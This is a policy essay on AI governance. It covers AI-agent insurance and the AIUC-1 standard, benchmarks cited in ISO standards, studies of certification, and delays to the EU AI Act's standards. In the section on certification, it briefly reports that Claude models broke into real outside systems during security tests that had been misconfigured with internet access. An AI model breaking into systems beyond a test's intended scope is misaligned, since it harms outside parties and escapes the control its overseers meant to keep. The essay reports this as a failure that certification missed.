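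OpenAI's scope is the most promising for safety because it includes models and the company's role as their producer, so an auditor could examine how the company manages training. The stated scope for Google and Microsoft lists products and services, so it is unclear how much of the development behind them the auditors examine.

### Insurance and AIUC-1

Insurers have a more direct interest in safety than most buyers, since they pay when something goes wrong. They can charge careful customers less, refuse to cover careless ones and reject claims from companies that let their precautions lapse. But insurance weakens a company's reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. He cites cases in which they did, and others in which insurers underpriced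 risks to win market share or encouraged box-checking.

The insurance market for AI agents is young. Most insurers' exposure still comes from policies not designed for autonomous systems, according to an industry report cited in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026). Insurers have started to exclude AI losses from general policies, which creates demand for separate cover. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes one such product for small firms.

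In 2025, a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard tied to insurance, for companies that sell or deploy AI agents. Its 51 requirements cover matters such as human oversight and running an agent's code in isolation from other systems. Companies must pass third-party tests every quarter. Rune Kvist, a co-founder of AIUC, told Fortune (2025) that certified systems could get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less if their cars have airbags.

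Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1, and that certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks. In August 2026 Lovable, whose platform lets people build software without programming skills, became the first certified coding-agent platform. Its customers are insured through Lloyd's of London against failures the standard is meant to prevent. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) identifies customers' procurement teams as the target, so insurance and purchasing work together here.

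AIUC-1 requires more of the product than ISO/IEC 42001 does. A report by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues compares how the two standards treat hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). AIUC-1 prescribes safeguards, such as filters that check answers against sources, and makes certification depend on test results. ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention hallucinations and requires the organisation to define and document its own checks. Three of the report's authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC, but they disclose this and acknowledge that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome.

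The security specialist Zeltser is more sceptical in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. This is a reasonable answer for frequent, insured losses, but not for harm that the policy excludes.

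Zeltser adds that the supplier chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify, and that paperwork alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society, the part of the standard that deals with catastrophe. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, companies must "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse, whereas a false refund policy would fall under the stricter rules for hallucinations.

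The insurer's limited liability helps explain the difference. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is worth $5 million a year to society. It saves the insurer nothing if the policy excludes such accidents. If the policy covers them but pays at most $50 million, the precaution saves the insurer only $25,000 a year, so the insurer is unlikely to offer a discount larger than that.

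Insurers have achieved a great deal where losses are smaller and more frequent. In 1894, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with fires from electrical equipment. In practice, products came to need its mark to be insured and to be sold in many shops. In 1996, Underwriters Laboratories introduced a standard for devices that cut the power when damaged wiring produces sparks, and the national electrical code required the devices three years later. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, home fires involving electrical failure fell by roughly a quarter, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Wiring and appliances also changed over those years, so the figures do not show how much the standard contributed.

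AIUC revises its standard every quarter, while ISO's revisions take several years. An expert who wants to influence insurance conditions might therefore do better to advise AIUC than to join SC 42. Committee work still has some indirect influence, because AIUC-1 maps its requirements to ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework.

### How a benchmark enters a standard

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests with a method for scoring the results. A standards committee can refer to a benchmark that developers already run instead of inventing a test. MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium, has taken this approach. Its benchmarks include MLPerf, for computing performance, and AILuminate, for safety.

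The process starts outside the standards committee, SC 42, when members of an MLCommons working group agree on what to measure, write the tests and publish a method that others can repeat. MLCommons then takes part in the committee as a technical contributor. Two standards on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, now cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing.

An example is not binding, so a developer can follow either standard and choose a different test, or run an MLCommons benchmark and accept a poor score. To have more force, a standard would have to require a particular test, or one of equal difficulty, and state what result counts as a failure.

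ISO/IEC 42119-8, which SC 42 is still drafting, could affect more tests than a single citation could. It will give guidance on building and using benchmarks and on assessing generative AI that responds to prompts. This includes red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A safety expert could propose, for example, that developers report how many attempts the testers made and what tools they had. Without that information, readers couldn't tell whether "no dangerous answers found" came from a month of skilled attacks or an afternoon of simple questions.

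MLCommons is also contributing to ISO/IEC 42003, which gives guidance on applying ISO/IEC 42001. MLCommons wants developers to use benchmarks during development and after release, as well as at a final check. This would connect a company's management system to evidence about its model, although the company could still ignore the guidance.

People with ties to the leading developers are involved in this work. The programme for ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 09 and 11 December* (2024) listed two of them in the session on safety testing: Peter Mattson, a Google engineer and president of MLCommons, and Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. Their involvement makes it more likely that developers will use the resulting tests, and also that the tests will suit them.

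Outsiders can join MLCommons' working groups without going through a national standards body, so a researcher can help write a test before any committee adopts it. A test becomes less useful when developers learn to score well on its published questions without making their models safer in other situations. Publishing tests for the most dangerous knowledge could also help people who would misuse it, but a standard could specify how to run such tests and leave the questions confidential.

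### Templates and tools

Engineers seldom read a standard in full. They more often encounter it through a compliance team's form, a cloud supplier's checklist, or a program that checks their code. ICC argues that community projects are the best source of practical guides and open-source tools, because formal committees are better suited to agreeing on requirements.

Suppose a compliance officer copies a field from a standard into the company's release form, asking for "people whom a failure could harm". Engineers must fill it in for every release, and someone may notice a group that the team had forgotten. By the tenth release, they may be pasting in the previous answer. Reusing old work is harder when a release tool blocks any release without new test results, although the tool doesn't check whether the tests were any good.

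A person who writes a useful template may reach many engineers within months, without anyone's vote. But a company that uses the template can delete a field as easily as it added it, so this route depends on managers who already want to do the work.

### Does certification change conduct?

Researchers have had decades to study management standards for quality and the environment. Their main difficulty is selection bias, because well-run companies find certification easier and would look better than their competitors even if certification changed nothing.

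In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies to compare adopters of the quality management standard ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not adopt it. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell only slightly, and the total cost of injuries did not fall. Matching cannot rule out that the adopters had more ambitious managers, but the pattern is plausible because customers favor certified suppliers and rarely ask about injuries to their workers.

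The results for ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, are more encouraging. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities classed as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others did, even after the researchers adjusted for each facility's record and for the possibility that cleaner facilities chose to certify. Pollution mostly harms outsiders, so this evidence is closer to the question about AI. But regulators could also measure and penalise these facilities' emissions, and the management system may have worked largely because of that.

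Some companies get certified without changing much. Olivier Boiral examined nine certified organisations in Canada for *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) and found that much of their compliance was ceremonial. Nine cases are too few to show how common this is.

An auditor who depends on a company for repeat business may not look very hard for problems. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The audits checked compliance with legal pollution limits, not an ISO standard. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some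 of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants' pollution fell by about 0.2 standard deviations.

This is the strongest of the four studies because random assignment removes the selection problem. It suggests who appoints and pays the auditor can matter as much as the text of the standard. A delegate could therefore do useful work on the rules for certification bodies, such as ISO/IEC 42006, even if the requirements for developers stayed the same.

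The evidence on AI companies is much weaker. ISO/IEC 42001 is fairly new, and most of the leading Western developers already have certificates, which leaves few similar uncertified companies to compare them with. Anthropic said its certification built on its existing safety work, so some of what the auditor approved was presumably already in place.

Certified developers can also make serious mistakes. In 2026 Anthropic, which had announced its certificate in January 2025, disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. The incidents show that a certified management system can miss a dangerous fault in a test, but not whether there would have been more incidents without it.

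### Routes to training and release decisions

Benchmarks are the clearest way for standards to influence the model itself. Developers test models during training and before release, and a bad result can lead them to retrain a model or delay its release. A standard that set a demanding test could affect those decisions if the leading companies accepted it, even if no law required a passing score. Certification could too, if it covered training and the auditor knew enough to question the company's risk criteria. Templates and release tools can also influence these decisions, but only as far as management allows.

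Procurement mostly affects products that businesses buy. AIUC-1 covers companies that build and deploy agents but has no controls for the suppliers of the underlying models. A company can require human approval before its agent sends money, but it cannot change how another company trained the model. Customers also cannot put pressure on a developer by refusing to buy a new model that it uses only internally.

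Insurance could reach developers directly, but the market alone is unlikely to make this happen. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for a single company, while Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. Such companies can do without an insurer that scrutinizes them too closely. Smaller developers are less able to go without insurance, but their existing policies almost certainly exclude the failure of critical infrastructure and several other kinds of catastrophe.

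Trout proposes that governments require the leading developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to insist on strict standards for training and release. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns, because that would add little outside scrutiny. The proposal is attractive, but it still relies on legal force because governments would have to require the insurance by law.

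## Whether standards arrive in time

A law can push companies towards a standard only if the standard exists when its duties take effect. The AI Act's standards were so late that the EU's legislators postponed the duties.

### The record so far

When the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards, it gave them just under two years. They missed that deadline and then an extended one, according to European Parliament Research. The main dates are:

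| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, due in April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| June 2025 | The Commission extends the missed deadline to August 2025 |
| October 2025 | After a second missed deadline, CEN and CENELEC agree to speed up the work; the public enquiry on prEN 18286 opens on the 30th |
| July 2026 | Legislators postpone the duties on high-risk systems; CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
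| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 and proposes a new regulation on standardisation |

The first deadline was optimistic. It allowed 23 months, while *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) puts the median time from a request to a finished European standard at 28.5 months. For more than a year of those 23 months, the Act was not yet in force. JTC 21 approved the project that became EN 18286 only in October 2024, so the standard took two years from approval to citation, which is fairly quick for a text that so many countries had to agree on.

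EN 18286 covers quality management, and the more technical standards are further behind. In July 2026, the Luxembourg government data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026) listed the risk management standard (prEN 18228) as still in development. It gave the same status to all three parts of the trustworthiness framework (prEN 18229), which cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and to the drafts on cybersecurity, bias and datasets. On 21 October, European Parliament Research still described every standard except EN 18286 as under development.

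CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have the delayed standards available by the end of 2026. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the other standards meet the end-of-2026 target and take equally long, they would give companies a presumption of conformity from about the end of March 2027, eight months before the first postponed duties apply. Kilian and colleagues found that companies need at least twelve months to prepare, and warned in March 2025 that the original timetable left six to eight. The postponement was supposed to solve this problem, but it may still leave companies too little time.

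### Why the drafts were late

Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, listed his explanations in *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations* (2025), a slide deck for a Danish conference. He wrote that the committee was standardising at the frontier of research and that its members disagreed about what the Act required. He added that some members tried to renegotiate the Act through the standards, and some put their own interests above the need to compromise.

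The committee's size made agreement harder. About 200 experts work in JTC 21 directly and more than 1,000 at national level. They include safety and security professionals, whose aims can conflict. For example, a safety engineer may want anyone nearby to be able to stop a machine, while a security engineer may want to restrict who can send it commands. Hallensleben describes consensus as the committee's second, invisible product, because it gives the texts their legitimacy. On that view, some of the delay was necessary to include so many interests.

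Adam Leon Smith, another participant, puts more weight on the Commission's request, which Smith says asked for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. Smith adds that harmonised standards have been late before. *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, a later post by Smith, describes heated arguments among the experts about working methods, participation rules and governance.

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI in Europe, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The interviews are mostly about how companies will comply, and the paper's explanation of the delays is based largely on earlier work. Some of that work is by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which found that JTC 21 struggled to agree on new projects. Industries also wanted different things from standards meant for all of them, and the standards depend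 on one another. For example, better data can make a system more accurate, but tuning for accuracy can entrench a bias in the data, so the groups writing those standards have to coordinate.

The authors have an interest in longer deadlines. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, and the interviewees are companies that will have to comply. Their twelve-month estimate is plausible, but a regulator might have given a shorter one.

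*Making digital regulation work*, citing a leaked assessment from February 2025, reports that the European Commission has criticised the number of documents. Kilian and colleagues count about 35 standardisation activities, although Smith warns that such figures overstate how many standards will support the Act. The Commission also blames the standardisation system as a whole. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* reports that the Commission ranks slow standard-setting among the ten worst barriers in the EU's single market.

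These explanations call for different remedies. If nobody knows how to test a system's robustness, a stricter deadline will only produce a vaguer clause, and an expert who brings a workable test could save the committee months. If the delay comes from too many people making too many demands, a delegate who adds more will make it worse. Both explanations are probably true of JTC 21, so a safety-minded expert should bring a short list of priorities and draft text that others can accept.

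### How the delay changed the law

Under the original Act, the duties for listed uses, such as hiring, would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. By September 2025, Hallensleben's slides had a question mark after the 2026 date. Kilian and colleagues had already mentioned postponement as a last resort, pointing out that in 2020 the EU had delayed its medical device rules by a year.

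In late 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with later dates by which the duties would apply regardless, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the European Parliament called for fixed dates instead, to give companies certainty.

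Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 adopted Parliament's approach. It moved the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The Official Journal of the European Union published it on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first duties would have started, so companies that had spent money preparing for August gained little from being ready on time.

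The fixed dates also reduced the incentive to stall. Under the Commission's version, a company could have put off its duties, up to the backstop, by prolonging arguments in a working group. Hallensleben's complaint about uncompromising participants does not show that anyone stalled to delay their duties, but a law should not reward stalling. Some of the incentive remains, because legislators have now shown that they will postpone duties when standards are late.

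Opinions differ on whether the delay was long enough, or useful at all. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, had asked for 24 months in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and argues that the delay only gave the EU more time. People who want stricter rules can agree with that last point, because the amendments changed when most of the duties start, but the committee still has to write the clauses it could not agree on.

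Using a harmonised standard is voluntary, but because the standards were missing, legislators postponed the duties for everyone, including companies that would never have used them. A job applicant whom biased software rejects in early 2027 will lack the Act's protection, even if the developer had planned to prove compliance its own way. An expert who helps a committee finish a decent standard sooner could therefore do some good even without improving its content, by removing an excuse for further delay.

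One late standard can also delay others. According to the amending regulation's recitals, new standards that combine the AI Act with older product laws should build on harmonised standards the Commission has already cited. For now, the drafters of a standard for AI in lifts, for example, would have only EN 18286 to build on.

### What the acceleration package gives up

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary set of measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the changes:

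- A small drafting group finishes the six most delayed drafts. Its members must already be active in the work, and the working groups then see each draft for information and final comments.
- If the public enquiry on a draft is positive, the committee skips the formal vote and publishes the text.
- In that case, comments from the enquiry wait for the next version, which JTC 21 starts preparing immediately after publication.

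The first measure has some merit, since six people can usually write a more coherent document than sixty. But it excludes newcomers from the stage when an expert can most influence the text, and it leaves ordinary working group members to review a nearly finished draft.

Postponing the comments is probably the greater loss. Suppose an expert reads the draft on human oversight during the enquiry and notices that a company could comply by having an employee click "approve" without reviewing anything. Normally the committee would consider the comment and could close the gap before the final vote. Under the package, if the national bodies approve the draft, the committee publishes it with the gap and deals with the comment in the next version. The expert could try to persuade several national bodies to vote against the whole draft, but those bodies may be reluctant to delay an overdue standard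 over one clause. The Commission might still catch the problem when it assesses the standard before citation.

EN 18286 went to a formal vote, which closed in June 2026, so the committee does not always skip that step. Outsiders can still comment on drafts that have not finished their enquiry, and a presentation on JTC 21 published by the Council of the EU includes a request that national bodies support newly appointed experts. The unfinished drafts on risk management, oversight and cybersecurity are also the ones where technical knowledge matters most. Someone who joins a national committee now is too late to choose the structure of these drafts but might correct a definition or a test. They would have a better chance of influencing the second versions, though any improvement would take effect later.

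### How far AI moves while a draft waits

AI capabilities can change a lot while a standard goes through its last stages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and the tasks are mostly in software.

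EN 18286 took 11.5 months to get from the opening of its enquiry to citation. If the length of task that AI agents can manage doubled every 3.6 months throughout, which is METR's rate, it would have doubled about 3.2 times, growing roughly ninefold. For example, if agents could manage a 20-minute task when the enquiry opened, they could manage a three-hour task by the time the standard had legal effect.

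The length of the tasks AI can do hardly affects much of EN 18286. A company should know who can approve a release and keep records of its tests, whether its software works on a task for 20 minutes or three hours. A standard on human oversight is more likely to become outdated as tasks get longer. If the drafters assumed that a person would check each step, the method might work for a 20-minute task with a dozen steps. Over three hours, the reviewer could face hundreds of steps and would probably start approving them unread.

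Defenders of the committees can reply that a well-written standard doesn't have to describe the latest technology. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) acknowledges that mature, shared methods for AI are still being developed. It argues that risk management and reproducible technical checks can still give providers and assessors stable evidence of conformity, even when they are uncertain about the model and its data.

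Drafters often make a clause last by removing the details that would have made it demanding. For example, "Test the system under the conditions in which people will use it, and record the results" will be sensible advice for decades, but it does not specify how much testing is enough, so a careless company can comply by doing very little.

They can partly avoid this by specifying the result and leaving the method open. Kilian and colleagues describe threshold-based standards of this kind, which let companies choose the most efficient way to reach a required level of performance. An oversight standard could require reviewers to catch 95% of the errors that a tester had secretly planted. Companies could then replace step-by-step checking with something better as tasks grew longer, and the threshold would still apply. It would be difficult, though, to get a committee to agree on the number.

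Most high-risk systems also change more slowly than the models METR tests. A bank may use the same credit-scoring software for years. The comparison is most worrying for standards for the leading models or products built directly on them.

### Faster kinds of document

Standards bodies already have quicker formats. A technical report sets no requirements, so there is less to disagree about. JTC 21 chose this format for its guide to the AI Act standards because it could write one very quickly, according to CEN-CENELEC. The committee's programme also includes a technical report with a checklist of AI risks and another on assessing effects on fundamental rights. Technical specifications and ISO's publicly available specifications are also quicker to agree on, and they can contain requirements. Carmakers could use the publicly available specification that became ISO 21448 for three years before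 the full standard replaced it.

An expert who mainly wants engineers to have a good method soon may do better with one of these formats. The method still has to get into a harmonised standard to carry legal weight in Europe, but an earlier document can save time by showing that it works.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models moved faster still. It had a second draft in December 2024, less than five months after the Act entered into force and ten months before JTC 21 opened its enquiry on prEN 18286. Hallensleben's comparison of the two processes suggests this was because the Commission's AI Office directed the work on the code and kept the final decision, whereas standards need the agreement of national bodies from about 25 countries. However, this also makes the quality of the code depend on one office's judgement.

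In the United States, NIST has tried to speed up the start of the process. In a pilot launched in 2025, it collects ideas from anyone interested, writes a preliminary text called a "zero draft" and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. The first subjects include documentation of datasets and models, and testing of AI systems. This could spare a committee the slow early months of deciding what a standard should contain, and it lets researchers contribute without a committee seat. The committee must still reach consensus afterwards, and JTC 21 lost much of its time at that stage.

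Companies also need time to implement a standard once it comes out, and just one can take 6 to 12 months, according to *Making digital regulation work*. Kilian and colleagues describe a German project to produce standards that software can read and apply, which would let companies check some properties of their models and data automatically. This would help much more with measurable requirements, such as an error rate, than with clauses that call for judgement.

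### The proposed regulation on standardisation

On 6 October 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs European standardisation. It wants to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The six-year average is much longer than the 28.5-month median that Kilian and colleagues report, possibly because the two figures count different stages. Meeting the four-year target would not be enough for AI, because EN 18286 took less than four years by either measure and its delay still forced legislators to change the Act.

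The other proposals could matter more. The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and specify when it may use common specifications, which officials write as a substitute for standards. It would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official standards bodies, under defined conditions, and let companies use interim results to support their claims of conformity. EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026) summarises a March hearing at which the official responsible for standards policy stressed that standards should be available when needed, especially in fast-moving sectors.

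If an interim text can support conformity, it matters more that experts help write the early drafts, because a flaw could reach companies before the public enquiry exposes it. Wider use of outside specifications could let experts bypass the slowest committees by developing a test in a smaller organisation and then having the EU recognise it.

The proposal would also create a Chief Standardisation Officer and a centre of excellence, and add rules on transparency and inclusiveness, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). Three organisations that represent small firms welcomed the proposal's aims but called for small firms to have a stronger voice, in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, so the new rules will probably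 come too late for the first set of AI Act standards. They are more likely to affect the second versions, including the comments that the acceleration package postpones.

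## Why committees settle on process requirements

Committees tend to write process requirements, under which a company must carry out or document an activity, such as assessing a risk. They less often write outcome requirements, under which the system itself must reach a stated, testable level. A late standard could still be worth waiting for if it set demanding tests.

In *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper written for the Ada Lovelace Institute more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, Galvagna (2023) expected JTC 21 to produce "procedure- and documentation-oriented standards". The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said in an interview for Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* that a focus on process can be unsatisfactory because it makes an outcome harder to enforce.

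### One requirement in three strengths

Suppose a committee is writing about software that ranks emergency calls, which the AI Act treats as a high-risk use. The worst failure is to rank an urgent call, such as one about a heart attack, as a call that can wait. The committee could choose any of these wordings:

- "The provider shall consider the risk that the system ranks urgent calls too low."
- "The provider shall test how often the system ranks urgent calls too low, and shall document the method and the results."
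- "The system shall rank no more than 1 in 200 urgent calls too low in the test described in Annex B."

Hardly anyone will oppose wording that only requires providers to consider the risk, because a company can comply by writing a paragraph. A consumer group may call this empty, but it is awkward to keep opposing a requirement to think about a danger.

Requiring a documented test is more contentious. Small firms will object to the cost, and large ones may not want to create records that a claimant could later obtain. Someone will ask how many calls are enough. The easiest way to settle these disputes is to let the provider decide, but a provider could then comply by testing 20 calls. A system that misses one urgent call in 20 would get through such a test without an error about 36% of the time.

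The threshold attracts the most objections, some of them good. To be 95% confident that a system meets the limit, a provider would need about 600 urgent calls without a miss, and a firm working in a language with few speakers may not have that many recordings. Doctors may disagree about which calls were urgent. A system that marks every call as urgent would pass, so the committee also needs a limit on false alarms, and the right balance between misses and false alarms depends on how many ambulances a region has. A company whose product misses 1 in 100 urgent calls will oppose the clause, and so may a patients' group that thinks 1 in 200 is far too many.

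If the committee decided by simple majority, members who wanted 1 in 50, 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 would probably end up near the middle. Under the consensus rule, either side can hold out against a number it opposes. A text without a number is easier for both sides to accept. The stricter side loses more from leaving it out, but may still prefer that to 1 in 50, which would give companies an official figure to use against their critics.

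### Missing measures

People find it harder to agree on a number when they also disagree about what to measure. Galvagna contrasts the AI Act with the EU's law on boats, which sets maximum noise levels in decibels. Legislators chose that limit themselves, and two engineers with sound meters should get roughly the same reading. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which leaves someone else to decide both what level is required and how to measure it.

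Bias is a good example of the difficulty. JTC 21's draft on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) says the draft will help determine how companies test for bias and what counts as fair.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have the required qualification. Software that makes no mistakes would shortlist 50 men and 30 women. It treats both groups equally if fairness is measured by error rates, but favours men if it is measured by selection rates. To equalise the selection rates, the software would have to reject qualified men or shortlist unqualified women. Testing can't settle which measure is right, since that depends partly on the law and partly on whether one thinks an employer should make up for unequal access to the qualification.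 A committee can avoid the choice by telling each provider to pick a suitable measure and record its reasons.

Authorities can still judge outcomes without a standard. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm showed job ads in a discriminatory way, and France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Napolitano reports that both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which had found a striking gender gap in who saw the ads. But it is easier to agree on a ruling about one algorithm than on a limit that thousands of companies must meet in advance.

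JTC 21 would still lack measures if every company employee left. The academics and campaigners who stayed would have to choose between equal error rates and equal selection rates, and they might not agree.

### One document for every sector

The Commission asked for standards that apply to all high-risk systems, whether they sort job applications, mark exams or help to run a power grid. A limit on missed emergency calls, for example, is useless for exam marking. Drafters therefore look for requirements that fit every system, and these tend to be about procedure, because every company can define a suitable measure, run a test and keep the results. Galvagna notes that earlier EU laws of this type mostly covered physical products with a limited range of uses, so their drafters seldom had this problem.

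A committee could write a general rule for working out how strict each test must be, as car engineers did with their integrity levels. It could also add an annex for each sector, or leave the numbers to specialist committees, such as those that will write the combined standards for AI in regulated products. All three options take time and need people who know the sector.

A standard's breadth is fairly easy to tell apart from company lobbying as a cause of missing thresholds. Breadth alone may explain why a general standard on accuracy has none. But if a committee covers only emergency calls, has an accepted test and still leaves out the threshold, someone probably gave it up in negotiation.

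### Unequal interests

Bargaining over a standard starts before anyone proposes a number. A working group often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, says companies respond by submitting their internal policies, and those that already have a policy can frame the discussion. The closer the standard is to a company's policy, the less the company has to change. A researcher with a better idea but no draft text has to argue for amendments to someone else's document.

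International standards have had the same problem. An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that requirements "cost industry a lot of money" and that lobbying by technology companies often kept ISO/IEC texts to recommendations.

The expert is anonymous and the organisation campaigns against corporate lobbying, so this account needs corroboration. Hallensleben provides a little. He said that many stakeholders prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements, and that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit participants, even when the non-profits mobilise all they can.

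### Who takes part

Nobody has published an official list of JTC 21's members, and the two available counts conflict.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Committee questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Searches of LinkedIn and other online sources | Questionnaire from JTC 21's inclusiveness task group, launched in March 2025 |
| Result | Of 143 people, 55% from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half |

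The European Commission has supported both conclusions. In January 2025, its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In February 2026, the Commission cited the questionnaire to the Ombudsman as evidence that industry was not the majority. The questionnaire went out only two months after the first statement, and the membership is unlikely to have changed enough in that time to explain the difference, which probably comes from the methods.

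A LinkedIn search finds people who advertise their committee work, which consultants have a commercial reason to do and civil servants may not bother with. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect this to bias its list, but it could not confirm every membership and acknowledged that the list was incomplete. More than 200 experts were registered at the time, so it had found fewer than three-quarters of them.

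The questionnaire came from a group led by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), and members who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer it. The European Commission cited the result without giving a response rate, and the full results are on a platform that outsiders cannot access.

The largest difference between the two counts may be how they treat consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory found 54 people from corporations and 24 from consultancies, and counted both groups as corporate to reach 55%. Without the consultants, the corporate share falls to 38%. If the questionnaire let consultants describe themselves as independents, both counts could be roughly accurate. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, so it is hard to know which treatment is fairer.

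Even in the questionnaire, four groups have to be combined to outnumber everyone else. The number of people who agree in a meeting can also be misleading. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions. This looked like consensus, but they all turned out to have the same line manager. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. Small organisations can be among those few. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every JTC 21 working group.

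Consumer groups and trade unions have less power in votes. The EU funds four organisations to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms, but only national bodies vote. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, civil society holds 4% of the places on the French AI committee and two of the 89 on the British one. Industry has 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch committee. The EU's annual operating grants for standards work average €1.37 million for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, which must cover every subject they work on, not only AI.

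The Commission defends a central role for industry, arguing that technical specifications take technical expertise to write and that companies are their main users. This is a good reason to have many engineers on the committees, but it does not justify having so few representatives of the people the systems might harm.

### Confidentiality and the Ombudsman's inquiry

CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate in the work. ETUC's newsletter on AI standards is meant to inform outsiders, but it refers readers to their national standards body for details because every ongoing project is confidential.

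A code of conduct also restricts what participants may say about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as forbidding them to reveal who the other participants are or whom they work for. The fuller wording in the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman is narrower. The restriction applies when someone uses meeting information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. Participants may read the code more broadly than they need to, since one from a non-profit organisation believed the rules forbade any discussion of who was on the committee.

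The Commission points out that anyone can register with a national body and ask to take part, and that members can see the minutes and the membership list. But the process is slow. The same participant waited nine months for access to the documents.

Confidentiality probably makes weak clauses more likely. A company can oppose a limit on missed emergency calls without its customers finding out, and a journalist cannot ask why the limit disappeared between drafts. Confidentiality may occasionally help, because an engineer can admit in a closed meeting that a test is affordable, even if their employer would not want the remark published.

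The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into these arrangements in September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The Commission had disclaimed responsibility for the process in January, but she doubted that it could, given what the Court of Justice had said about the Commission's duty to monitor the work.

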